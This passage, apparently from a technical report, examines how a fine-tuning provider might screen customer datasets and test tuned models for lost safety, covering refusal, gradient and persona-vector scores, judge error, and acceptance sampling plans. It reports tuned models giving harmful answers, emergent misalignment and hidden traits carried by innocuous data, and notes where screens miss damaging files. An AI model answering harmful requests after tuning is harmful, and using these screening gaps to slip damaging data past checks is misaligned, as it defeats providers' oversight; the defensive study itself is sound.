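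The score does well on Wang and colleagues' main datasets. Before tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 34.2 per cent of the SafeOff prompts, compared with 2.0 and 8.0 per cent of the prompts in two comparison sets that did less damage. A sample of 200 prompts from each set would easily separate them, with about 68 refusals against 4 and 16. The researchers also trained the model on four matched datasets of 100 records each, which had the same answers but different refusal rates.

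| Prompts refused before tuning | Mean harm after tuning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

A different experiment in the same paper is much less encouraging. Wang and colleagues set up nine controlled conditions in which the model refused between 33 and 100 per cent of the training prompts, and they measured attack success after training. The rank correlation between refusal rate and attack success was only 0.10, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the conditions in the same order and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. Two conditions with refusal rates of 91 and 94 per cent had attack success rates of 69 and 5 per cent, respectively.

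Wang and colleagues attribute such differences to what the model learns from the data. If it can fit the training answers with a narrow rule, its other refusals largely remain. The researchers have no way to measure in advance whether a dataset allows such a rule, so a provider that sees a refusal rate of 90 per cent can't predict whether the model's other refusals will remain.

The correlation of 0.10 is very uncertain. With nine points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, and each condition had only one training run. Every condition had a refusal rate of at least 33 per cent, so the experiment doesn't test whether a file at 35 per cent is riskier than one at 5 per cent, which is the comparison a provider would usually make. A high refusal rate is a good reason to test the tuned model more thoroughly, but it is a poor estimate of how much damage the fine-tuning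 has done.

A file with a low refusal rate can still be harmful. The comparison set of 100 Alpaca records had a refusal rate of 2.0 per cent, yet it raised mean harm on AdvBench from 1.01 to 1.59. A base model is also unlikely to refuse ordinary coding requests or number sequences, so the score probably misses insecure code and subliminal learning completely.

Many honest customers would get high scores. A pharmacy asks about doses, a security company about malware, an addiction charity about drugs, and a moderation team about abusive posts. Some will have turned to fine-tuning because the base model kept refusing their requests. Their files may also mix different kinds of records, which makes the average harder to interpret. If a customer combined a set like SafeOff with twice as many ordinary records that the model didn't refuse, the refusal rate would fall from 34 to about 11 per cent,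 but the number of refused prompts would stay the same. A provider should therefore look at the number of refusals as well as the rate.

### Similarity to known harmful data

Training on a record changes the model's weights in a particular direction, which the training software calculates as a gradient. If an innocuous record and a harmful one have similar gradients, training on the innocuous record should also make the harmful answer more likely. For a single small training step, this effect is roughly the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients, which is large when they point the same way.

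He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, scored each training record by its gradient. They averaged the gradients of ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and separately those of the same ten requests with safe answers. A record's score is its gradient's inner product with the harmful average minus its inner product with the safe average. They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, because those tokens usually show whether the model will refuse. They also tried a score that needs less computation. It compares the model's representation (its internal activity) at the end of an answer with its representation at the end of known harmful answers.

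To test the scores, He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 records at a time. The table shows the harmful-answer rate after training, counting only answers the judge gave the maximum harm score. The rate was zero before training.

| 100 records used for training | Alpaca | Dolly | GSM8K maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% | 41.0% |
| Highest gradient scores | 66.5% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
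| Highest representation scores | 71.0% | 31.8% | 18.3% |

Both scores found records in Alpaca and Dolly that were damaging despite containing nothing harmful. On GSM8K, the representation score got the order wrong. The 100 records it ranked lowest produced a rate of 47.3 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent for the 100 it ranked highest. The gradient score worked only with the safe examples. When He and colleagues left them out, the highest-ranked Dolly records produced a rate of 4.9 per cent and the lowest-ranked 47.9 per cent.

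The highest-scoring records were often lists or maths. When the harmful examples concerned illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca records were requests for a list. With examples of hate speech, 32 were maths or unit conversions. The averages matter more to a provider. Random selections had an average similarity of −0.0395 to the harmful gradients, with a standard deviation of 0.0032 across five samples. The maths dataset GSM8K averaged 0.01 and lists averaged 0.05, about 15 and 28 standard deviations above the random average. A provider that used random selections as its baseline for normal data would therefore flag harmless maths and list datasets, such as those from a maths tutor or a recipe publisher.

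Whether such an alarm is false depends on the model. The maths records weakened Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety, so a provider would want to know about them even though the customer meant no harm. But the same kind of data can damage one model far more than another. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with DirectHarm4, training on 10,000 Alpaca records raised the harmful-answer rate from 12.75 to 23.75 per cent for Llama-3-8B and from 9.5 to 61.75 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

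These scores did poorly in later tests on other models. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked the records of Alpaca and Dolly by score and picked five sets of 1,000, from the highest scores to the lowest. (This is a different group from the one behind SafeOff.) They then trained three models on each set. If a score works, the harmful-answer rate should fall steadily from the first set to the last. It did so in one of six cases with He and colleagues' gradient score and in none with their representation score. When Qwen3-8B was trained on Dolly records, the harmful-answer rate was 3.5 per cent for the set with the highest gradient scores and 38.7 per cent for the middle set.

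Their own score compares the weight change from each record with two directions, one obtained by training the model on harmful answers and the other by training it on examples of safe preferences. The score ordered the five sets correctly in ten of twelve cases. They adjust for the size of the weight change because otherwise records with short answers tend to score too high. This would matter for an honest customer who trains a model to sort complaints using one-word labels. Scores from Qwen3-8B also ordered the sets correctly for Qwen3-32B, where the rates ranged from 28.9 per cent down to 2.0 per cent, so a provider might be able to screen data for a large model with a small one.

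All these experiments rank records within one dataset, so they show which parts of Alpaca are riskier than the rest but don't compare different customers' files. A provider has to decide whether one customer's whole file is riskier than another's, and a score that ranks records well within each file may still be poor at comparing whole files.

The same is true of Reddy and colleagues' test on insecure code. They compared 6,000 insecure records with 6,000 closely matched secure ones, scoring each by how much its gradient resembled those of misaligned answers from a model trained on insecure code. An insecure record scored higher than a secure one 60.4 per cent of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5 per cent for a Mistral model. The Qwen figure is too low to judge individual records, but under the bell-curve assumption it corresponds to a shift of 0.37σ, and the average of 1,000 records would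 give a z of nearly 12. To make this comparison, the provider would need matched secure code, which customers don't supply. Reddy and colleagues also took the gradients from models that were already misaligned, which a provider would have only after a similar job had gone wrong.

The method makes screening take much less computation, since it calculates gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. It also works somewhat better than a language-model judge that reads the text. After a small Qwen model was trained on all of Tulu 3, 47.7 per cent of standard attacks on it succeeded. Removing the 20 per cent of records with the highest gradient scores cut this to 37 per cent, while removing the 20 per cent that the judge rated worst left it at 47.3 per cent. The gradient method still left most of the weakness in place, and the records it removed included many simple coding tasks, word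 problems and failed attempts to run a program, which any software company might have in its files.

Other evidence suggests caution about using one model to score data for another. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores of this general kind work best when the model that computes them is also the one being trained on the data. Rating how harmful each record looks also found influential records, but the study's data was bad advice, where the harm is visible in the text.

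These readings also may not identify the dataset. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a reading at the first training step predicted fairly well which test prompts would shift during training. But the reading for one dataset predicted the shifts caused by another nearly as well. The readings mostly reflected which prompts shift easily under any training, so they could not be used to pick out the dangerous dataset.

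### Projection on a trait direction

An inspector can look for a particular trait instead of comparing records with harmful examples. A persona vector, introduced in 2025, is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the difference between the average activity in two groups of responses. Software can produce the vector from a plain description of the trait. To screen a file, the provider measures how far each training answer lies along this direction and averages the results.

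Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to compliance, the tendency to do what a request asks. They take 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and subtract the model's average activity on the refusals from its average activity on the harmful answers. The result is the compliance direction, v. For a training prompt x with the customer's answer y′ and the base model's own answer y, the score is

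(h(y′) − h(y)) · v

Here h is the network's average activity over an answer, at the layer where complying and refusing are easiest to distinguish. The score estimates how much more compliant the customer's answer is than the model's own. Because generating an answer to every prompt takes a lot of compute, Zhang and colleagues use the activity at the end of the prompt in place of h(y).

This score identified damaging records more reliably than Llama Guard or He and colleagues' gradient method in most of the reported tests. After training on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca records, Llama-3-8B answered 63.75 per cent of the harmful requests in DirectHarm4. After training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring records, it answered 1.5 per cent, compared with 12.75 per cent for the base model.

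Removing the highest-scoring records prevented only part of the damage. Zhang and colleagues removed the top-scoring 20 per cent of 10,000 Alpaca records and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the rest. The harmful-answer rate was 32.5 per cent, compared with 61.75 per cent without filtering and 11.0 per cent for the base model. With Dolly, filtering lowered the rate from 80.5 to 47.0 per cent. The damage evidently isn't confined to a few bad records, which is a reason to judge the file as a whole.

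Zhang and colleagues also averaged the score over each of several datasets, which is closer to what a provider needs. The averages had a correlation above 0.9 with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the answers were. This is limited support, because the datasets contained both acceptances and refusals, which a compliance score ought to separate. The test doesn't show whether the average can distinguish a damaging file from a harmless one when both are full of helpful answers, as nearly every customer's file is. Open-ended questions with long answers tended to do more damage in their experiments, so a publisher's harmless file of essays or stories might also score high.

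Trait directions capture something that a check for factual errors would miss. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers written in an evil character and on answers that were merely incorrect. The evil answers produced much stronger misalignment and left general knowledge almost unchanged, while the incorrect ones lowered knowledge scores and caused almost no misalignment by the researchers' strict definition. But an ordinary content filter should catch many openly malicious answers, so trait directions would be most useful for traits that are harder to see in one answer, such as flattery.

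Part of the movement along any such direction comes from fine-tuning itself. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of a Qwen model, each tuned for a different trait. The changes in internal activity all shared a common direction, which made up about half the size of each change. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's animal preferences shifted irregularly even when the training data came from a teacher with no preference. A provider that uses a trait score to make a forecast should therefore compare it with results from harmless jobs, because those jobs also change the model.

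The inspector also has to know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method for subliminal learning that avoids this requirement. If one teacher model writes several datasets, its hidden trait should change the student's weights in much the same way each time, while the effect of the subject matter varies. The method trains the same base model separately on each dataset and looks for directions in which the weights change consistently. A provider would need several files from the same teacher and would have to run a training job on each, so the method could help with a customer who returns often but not with a single upload.

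### Comparison with a reference set

The provider could use a two-sample test to check whether the records in a customer's file could have come from the same source as a reference collection of past files that caused no trouble. In a simple version, software converts each record into a list of numbers that represents its content, then measures the distance between the averages of the two sets. The provider then shuffles the records between the sets many times, recalculating the distance each time, to see how large a distance chance would produce.

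The test is attractive because nobody has to specify the harm in advance. But the provider already knows that a customer's data will differ from what the model has seen, since that is why customers fine-tune. With enough records, the test will report a difference for nearly every honest file. This is the problem of customer-to-customer variation again, and here a larger file makes it worse, because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The provider would have to check whether the distance is unusual compared with the distances among honest files, which requires many past files for each type of customer.

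No one appears to have published a trial of a formal two-sample test as a screen for fine-tuning jobs, but the SafeOff experiments include a related result. Wang and colleagues considered predicting damage partly from how easily altered prompts could be told from the originals using the base model's internal activity. Eight examples were enough to separate the two sets in every controlled condition, whether the later damage was large or small. Because the measure was always at its maximum, it couldn't help predict the damage.

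A different reference set could make the comparison more informative. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that refusals are more fragile when a customer's data closely resembles the developer's safety training data, and measures that resemblance by the similarity of the model's internal representations. A screen based on this score would flag files that are close to the reference set, whereas a comparison with past harmless files flags those that are far from it. The provider is well placed to use the score because it has its own safety data, which outsiders usually don't. But that data consists largely of sensitive requests, so the score would probably flag many of the same honest pharmacies and security companies as the refusal score.

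### An agent that reads the file

A language model can also read the records and try to predict what the file would teach, but this is difficult. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked leading models to predict whether training on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given kind of misbehaviour, such as flattery or deception. Each forecaster saw 100 records and a description of the model to be tuned. Its score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and the forecasters scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

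Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the work into steps. An agent based on GPT-5 searches a file of 1,000 records, reads 100 to 200 of them and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns and how common they are. Another step rates how consistently these patterns push a model towards each kind of misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often each kind of misbehaviour increased in earlier training runs and how the base model behaved before training. The system scored 0.801 on models and datasets it had not been trained on.

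The most useful rating measured the strongest push towards any kind of misbehaviour, and had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of kinds that actually increased. Differences between datasets also explained more of the outcomes than differences between models did, which supports inspecting the data.

These results come from multiple-choice tests. Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove records from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. Models trained on the remaining records usually did better on such tests, but in open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1 the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agent also relies on recognising patterns in text, so it would probably miss a hidden trait carried by lists of numbers.

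Having an agent read every record is expensive enough to make sampling worthwhile, and the formula for sampled records then applies to patterns too. If a pattern occurs in 1 per cent of a large file, a random sample of 100 to 200 records has a 63 to 87 per cent chance of including at least one instance, and one instance may not look like a pattern. Searching can work better than random reading if the agent knows what to search for. Chen and colleagues tested only files of 1,000 records, far smaller than many that customers may upload.

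## How noisy measurements of a tuned model are

Inspecting the training data gives only a rough idea of the damage, so a provider also has to measure the tuned model, usually by how often it gives harmful answers. Before deciding what rate is too high, the provider needs to know how much the rate would vary if it repeated the measurement.

Factories run a gauge study before they set limits, to check whether their measuring instruments are precise enough. If a shaft may be up to 0.05 millimetres too wide, and readings of a single shaft vary by that much, inspectors will reject good shafts and accept bad ones, however sensible the limit is. JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026), a statistical software guide, describes a version of the study in which several operators measure each part several times. The analyst then works out how much of the variation comes from the parts, the operators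 and the act of measuring.

Repeatability is the variation between readings of the same part taken with the same measuring system within a short time. For a tuned model, it is how much the result varies when the provider retests the same model. ASTM's industrial standard *E2782 10* defines reproducibility as the variation between operators who measure identical items by the same method. Fraser and colleagues use the term for the variation between models produced by repeating the same fine-tuning job. The analogy is loose, because repeating the job produces a new model instead of measuring the old one again, but the provider needs both figures.

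### Where the variation comes from

| Source | How to estimate it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Compare results across prompts | More prompts |
| Random decoding | Ask the same model the same prompts again | More prompts, or more answers per prompt |
| Random seed in training | Run the same job again with other seeds | More training runs |
| Number of epochs | Test the checkpoint from each epoch | Testing the copy the customer will use |
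| Judge | Compare its labels with people's labels | A better judge, or a correction for its errors |

Decoding is the step in which a model picks its next word. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word. The random seed determines the order of the training records and, with LoRA, the starting values of the added weights. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

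Suppose a provider tests one tuned model with n prompts and collects k answers to each. Leaving aside the judge's systematic errors, the variance of the measured rate is roughly

T + P/n + D/(nk)

T is the variance in the true rate between models from repeated runs of the same job. P measures how much the chance of a harmful answer differs from prompt to prompt. D measures the random variation in results for the same prompt, averaged over the prompts, and includes any random errors by the judge. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation due to prompts from the variation due to decoding in this way, building on *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024).

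More prompts reduce the second and third terms, more answers per prompt reduce only the third, and neither affects T. If the true rate averages p and the provider collects one answer per prompt, the last two terms add up to p(1 − p)/n. For example, if the average rate is 10 per cent and the standard deviation between training runs is 2 percentage points, the total standard deviation is 3.6 points with 100 prompts, 2.2 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 10,000. Adding prompts beyond about 1,000 therefore makes little difference.

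Whether T counts as an error depends on what the provider wants to know. If it wants to know whether the model the customer will use is safe, it can ignore the models that other seeds would have produced. But T matters if the provider wants to judge the dataset, or to tell whether a customer's result is unusual. In the illustration, about one tuned model in six has a true rate above 12 per cent, so two identical jobs could fall on opposite sides of a threshold even if the provider measured both perfectly.

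The provider can remove much of the prompt variation by giving the base model and the tuned model the same prompts and comparing the answers prompt by prompt. Wang shows that on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if each model answers a separate sample of problems once. A difference of 2 to 4 points is typically enough when both models answer the same problems several times. The gain may be smaller for safety tests, and the comparison can't detect behaviour that the chosen prompts never trigger.

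### Fraser and colleagues' repeated jobs

Fraser and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two datasets of 14,624 records each, Dolly and a random subset of Alpaca. They ran each of the four combinations of model and dataset with five seeds for five epochs and saved a checkpoint after every epoch, which made 100 checkpoints. Their experiment with the model's own answers added another 50. They tested the models on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, ten in each of 44 categories, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

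The judge was a version of Mistral-7B that SORRY-Bench's developers had tuned on human labels. In their tests it agreed with people with a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people and the judge each label half of the answers harmful, a kappa of 0.81 means they disagree on about 9.5 per cent of the answers. Fraser and colleagues ran the judge in a compressed form to save memory, so its accuracy in their study may have been slightly different.

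When the same models were tested five times at temperature 0.7, the results generally varied more for tuned models than for base models. A tuned Llama model asked to insult Asian students, for example, scolded the user in one run and called the students an enemy and a threat to the nation in another.

The largest difference between identical jobs came from Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, where the harmful-answer rate ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. SAS's *Average and Range Method* describes a shortcut from gauge studies that estimates a standard deviation by dividing the range by a constant. The constant for five readings is 2.33, because five random draws from a bell curve span 2.33 standard deviations on average. The estimated standard deviation is therefore 0.09 ÷ 2.33, or about 0.04.

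That estimate is probably too high, because 0.09 is the largest range among 20 groups of five at this temperature (two models, two datasets and five epochs). If the groups were independent and had the same true spread, a largest range of 0.09 would suggest a standard deviation of only about 0.02. The groups are not fully independent, since successive epochs belong to the same training runs, so a standard deviation between 0.02 and 0.03 seems more reasonable.

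The range also reflects variation in both training and decoding. With 440 prompts and a rate near 0.78, decoding alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.02, if every prompt had the same chance of a harmful answer. The extreme case is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the seed. The five models still differed at temperature 0, which removes most of the decoding noise. That is better evidence, but Fraser and colleagues show those results only in a graph.

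Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always raised the average rate for the Llama models and had no clear effect on the Mistral models. For Llama, the ranges at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher who tested only one model per setting might have concluded the opposite. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at every setting that users can choose, including extreme ones.

They also ran five Alpaca jobs on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and the results varied widely at both temperatures. Some of the tuned models' answers were more toxic than the base model's, although the harmful-answer rate had fallen. One model tuned on Dolly produced a death threat, which the base model never did. The harmful-answer rate measures how often a model complies, so it can miss a change in how bad the answers are.

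### Epochs and benchmarks

In these experiments, the harmful-answer rate of the open models either rose with further epochs or stayed at its raised level. A year later, in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, the same research group (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets. Safety again got worse, usually in the first one or two epochs, but then it recovered. For both 8-billion-weight models, the final rate was close to that of the base model. The two studies used different datasets, training settings and judges, so it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement. A provider that keeps several checkpoints should test each one the customer can deploy.

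The choice of benchmark can reverse the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources. After training on GSM8K maths problems, their larger Llama model was safer than the base model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another of the four. More prompts from SORRY-Bench would not have revealed this, because P/n describes the error from drawing a limited number of prompts of one kind, and other benchmarks contain different kinds.

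### Repeated tests of one model

Later studies help quantify decoding noise. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four untuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt ran 20 times on each model, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. The label changed at least once for 18 to 28 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable.

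These figures matter less to a provider that wants an overall rate, because changes in opposite directions largely cancel. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, the label of a single answer matched the majority label of five answers 90.3 per cent of the time. On a test of 440 prompts, that implies that random decoding gives the overall rate a standard deviation of less than 2 percentage points. At temperature 0, agreement was 98.7 per cent. Some variation remained because small rounding differences on graphics processors can change an answer even when the software always picks the most likely word.

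Small tests are much noisier. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated a safety test of 100 attack prompts five times on each of six models and found standard deviations of up to 4.8 points. Part of that variation came from randomness in the attack method.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) used only eight scenarios, each with one model questioning another over several turns. For the models with intact safety training, the score from one run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The average of nine runs differed by only 0.9 points, but the two averages had to be close because the nine runs were among the ten. If the runs are independent, a nine-run average is typically about 3 points from the true long-run score.

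### Repeated training of larger models

Both of Fraser and colleagues' open models have about 7 billion weights or fewer. No one appears to have repeated their experiment on much larger models, but two studies from 2026 repeated other kinds of fine-tuning and still found variation between seeds.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested for emergent misalignment by tuning 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. A judge scored answers to 240 prompts from 0 to 10 for alignment. Insecure code led to significantly worse scores with both seeds in two models and with only one seed in three others. For Llama-3.1-70B, the score gap between insecure and secure code was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other. DeepSeek-V3.1, the larger of the two models that showed the effect with both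 seeds, had gaps of 3.06 and 4.42.

Two similar results can fall on either side of a cut-off, so a result that is significant with one seed and not the other doesn't prove that the seeds had very different effects. Each gap also contains the noise of two training runs. But a provider that uses a cut-off would face the same problem, and for three of those five models, a single run could have missed the effect.

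The other study, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), measured accuracy instead of safety in models with 21 to 36 billion weights that were trained to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training recipes, the researchers ran one recipe three times with different seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any difference between recipes that they had been trying to explain. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, larger than the 3.4-point margin of error from the choice of 1,000 questions.

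Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation with any precision. These three also look more like two normal runs and one failure than like ordinary variation. If training occasionally fails this way, a standard deviation describes the risk poorly, and a handful of repeats may not include a failure.

Fixing the seed doesn't solve the problem. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that training runs with the same seed still differed slightly under the software's default settings, and that a special mode made them identical without extra overhead. But identical runs only hide the variation, because the provider sees the same draw repeatedly and can't tell how far it is from the average.

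### Errors by the judge

A judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it labels acceptable. If θ is the true harmful-answer rate, the measured rate is on average

θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. A base model with a true rate of 2 per cent then has a measured rate of 6.7 per cent, and most of the answers the judge flags are acceptable. A tuned model with a true rate of 10 per cent has a measured rate of 13.5 per cent. The true rise of 8 points is measured as 6.8, so the judge's errors distort the difference between the models much less than they distort either rate.

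Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for this. People label a sample of the answers, and the tester uses those labels to estimate the judge's two error rates, then solves the equation for θ. Estimating the error rates from a sample adds uncertainty. In one of their examples, where the judge has 90 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity, a 95 per cent confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 human labels, even with unlimited test prompts.

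The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the base model's answers and the tuned model's. Suppose that fine-tuning leaves the true rate at 2 per cent but gives the answers an unusual style, which lowers the invented judge's specificity from 95 to 92 per cent. The measured rate then rises from 6.7 to 9.6 per cent. Correcting with the old error rates gives 5.5 per cent, more than twice the true rate.

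Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with biology exam questions. The judges marked one model's answers much more accurately than another's, and a correction that assumed equal error rates ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. Gautam and colleagues, however, found that reliable judges disagreed mainly about the overall level of safety, and much of that disagreement disappears when the same judge scores both models. A base model and its tuned version are presumably more alike than Fiedler's two unrelated models, so comparing their scores is often reasonable.

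The measurement can still fail badly for an ordinary customer. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions, some of the models began to answer harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, the judge, labelled many of these useless answers unsafe. For Qwen-3-8B, the measured rate of unsafe answers rose from 6.8 to 35.8 per cent. The researchers attribute such jumps to a loss of coherence that the judge misclassified as a loss of safety, and they recommend always checking whether the answers are coherent as well. A company's model trained to sort complaints with one-word labels could fail a safety test for the same reason.

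A judge can also label answers consistently and still disagree with other judges. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same score 94 per cent of the time when it marked an answer twice, but its agreement with GPT-4.1-mini had a kappa of only 0.65. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 answers. One labelled 5.6 per cent of them as fully helping with the harmful request, and the other labelled 8.3 per cent that way. A provider that changes its judge therefore has to measure the base model again before making any comparison.

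### What to measure before setting a threshold

The cheapest step is to test a few tuned models several times each, at the temperatures customers will use. This shows how much noise decoding and the judge add, and whether the provider needs more prompts or more answers per prompt. People should also label a sample of answers from the base model and from several kinds of tuned model, including some that give very short answers, to show whether the judge's error rates differ between models.

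Training variation is harder to measure because a provider normally runs a customer's job only once. The provider can estimate T by training repeatedly on a fixed set of reference datasets, using a different seed each time. These datasets should resemble those in real customer jobs and include some known to leave safety intact and some known to weaken it. Published figures cannot replace these measurements. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the variation depends on the model, the tasks and the test together, so each developer has to measure its own.

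Five runs of one reference job are too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably. If the results follow a bell curve, the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. *Analysis of repeatability*, from the engineering handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, deals with the same problem by pooling estimates. In its example, a probe measures the resistivity of a silicon wafer six times a day on 12 days. The daily standard deviations differ almost threefold, but pooling them gives a stable figure.

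A provider could likewise run 12 reference jobs six times each and pool the results. The true standard deviation would then lie between about 0.85 and 1.2 times the estimate. OpenAI charged Fraser and colleagues $17.42 for one Alpaca job on GPT-4o-mini in June 2025. At that price, the 72 runs would cost about $1,250, a small sum for a company that sells fine-tuning, although larger models would cost more.

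Pooling makes sense only if the jobs vary by similar amounts. Damaged models may well vary more than safe ones, in which case the provider should keep separate figures for the two groups. It should also check individual results for occasional failures like the one in the Greek experiment. It needs a new set of reference runs for every base model and training method it offers, and again whenever it changes the prompts or the judge.

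## Setting an acceptance rule for the tuned model

Once a provider knows how noisy its measurements are, it can decide which results should block a tuned model. OpenAI blocks a model that fails too many test prompts in any of 13 safety categories. This amounts to an acceptance plan (n, c) for each category, where n is the number of test prompts and c is the most failures allowed. OpenAI keeps its values of n and c secret, but anyone can calculate how well a given pair would work.

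### The operating characteristic curve

Suppose a tuned model's true harmful-answer rate in one category is p, and the test prompts are independent random draws from the requests that the category covers. The number of harmful answers then follows a binomial distribution. The plan accepts the model if that number is anything from 0 to c, so the chance of acceptance is the sum

P(accept) = Σ C(n, d) pᵈ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, for d = 0, 1, …, c

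where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose which d of the n prompts fail. A graph of this probability against p is the plan's operating characteristic curve. The table gives points on the curve for two plans, (100, 4) and the worked example in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, which is (52, 3).

| True harmful-answer rate | Accepted by (100, 4) | Accepted by (52, 3) |
|---|---|---|
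| 1% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 94.9% | 98.0% |
| 3% | 81.8% | 93.0% |
| 4% | 62.9% | 84.5% |
| 5% | 43.6% | 73.9% |
| 6% | 27.7% | 62.0% |
| 8% | 9.0% | 39.4% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 22.3% |

A perfect test would accept every model with a true failure rate below some limit and reject every model above it, so its curve would be a vertical step. Real curves slope, so tests wrongly reject some models below the limit and accept some above it. The plan (100, 4) allows 4 failures in 100, which is easy to misread as a strict 4 per cent limit on the true failure rate. It rejects 18 per cent of models with a true rate of 3 per cent and accepts 28 per cent of those with a true rate of 6 per cent.

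### Designing a plan from two points

According to NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, inspectors usually either look up a plan in published tables or specify two points on the curve and solve for n and c. The second method suits a provider better because the provider has to state which models it wants to accept and which to stop.

The provider chooses a harmful-answer rate it tolerates and a higher rate it wants to reject. It also sets the false alarm rate it will accept at the first and the miss rate it will accept at the second. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives 1 to 20 per cent as the typical range for both error rates. Suppose the provider tolerates 2 per cent harmful answers, wants to reject 8 per cent, and allows false alarms in 5 per cent of cases and misses in 10 per cent. The equations for the sample size and cutoff have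 no simple solution, but a computer search finds that the smallest plan meeting both conditions tests 98 answers and accepts the model if at most 4 are harmful. Testing 100 answers with the same cutoff gives nearly the same plan, which wrongly rejects a 2 per cent model 5.1 per cent of the time and accepts an 8 per cent model 9.0 per cent of the time.

The number of prompts needed depends largely on the gap between the two points. To reject models at 4 per cent instead of 8, with the same error rates, the provider would need about 620 prompts in the category.

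These figures assume a perfect judge. The invented judge from the discussion of measurement noise catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of acceptable ones. With that judge, a model with a true rate of 2 per cent has a measured rate of 6.7 per cent, and the plan (100, 4) would reject this acceptable model 81 per cent of the time. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit using the formula that links true and measured rates. Applied here, the formula changes 2 and 8 per cent to 6.7 and 11.8 per cent. The gap between these rates is smaller relative to the sampling noise, so a plan with the same error rates needs nearly three times as many prompts.

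Feng and colleagues also allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, which a provider has to estimate from human-labelled answers. They presume that the model is over the limit and certify it only if the measured rate is clearly lower. Suppose the limit is 8 per cent, the test has 1,000 prompts, and people have labelled 100 harmful and 100 acceptable answers. If the chance of certifying a model exactly at the limit is set at 5 per cent, their formula requires a measured rate below about 8.1 per cent instead of 11.8. More than three quarters of the variance behind that allowance comes from uncertainty about how often the judge wrongly flags acceptable answers, so in this example the provider would gain more from labelling more acceptable answers than from adding test prompts.

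### Many categories

A provider that tests several categories and blocks a model for failing any of them is more likely to reject an acceptable model than if it tested only one. Suppose the provider uses (100, 4) in each of ten categories, and a model has a true rate of 2 per cent in all of them. The model passes each category with probability 0.949 and all ten with probability 0.949¹⁰ = 0.59, so the provider rejects an acceptable model 41 per cent of the time. With 13 categories, as at OpenAI, the figure would be 49 per cent.

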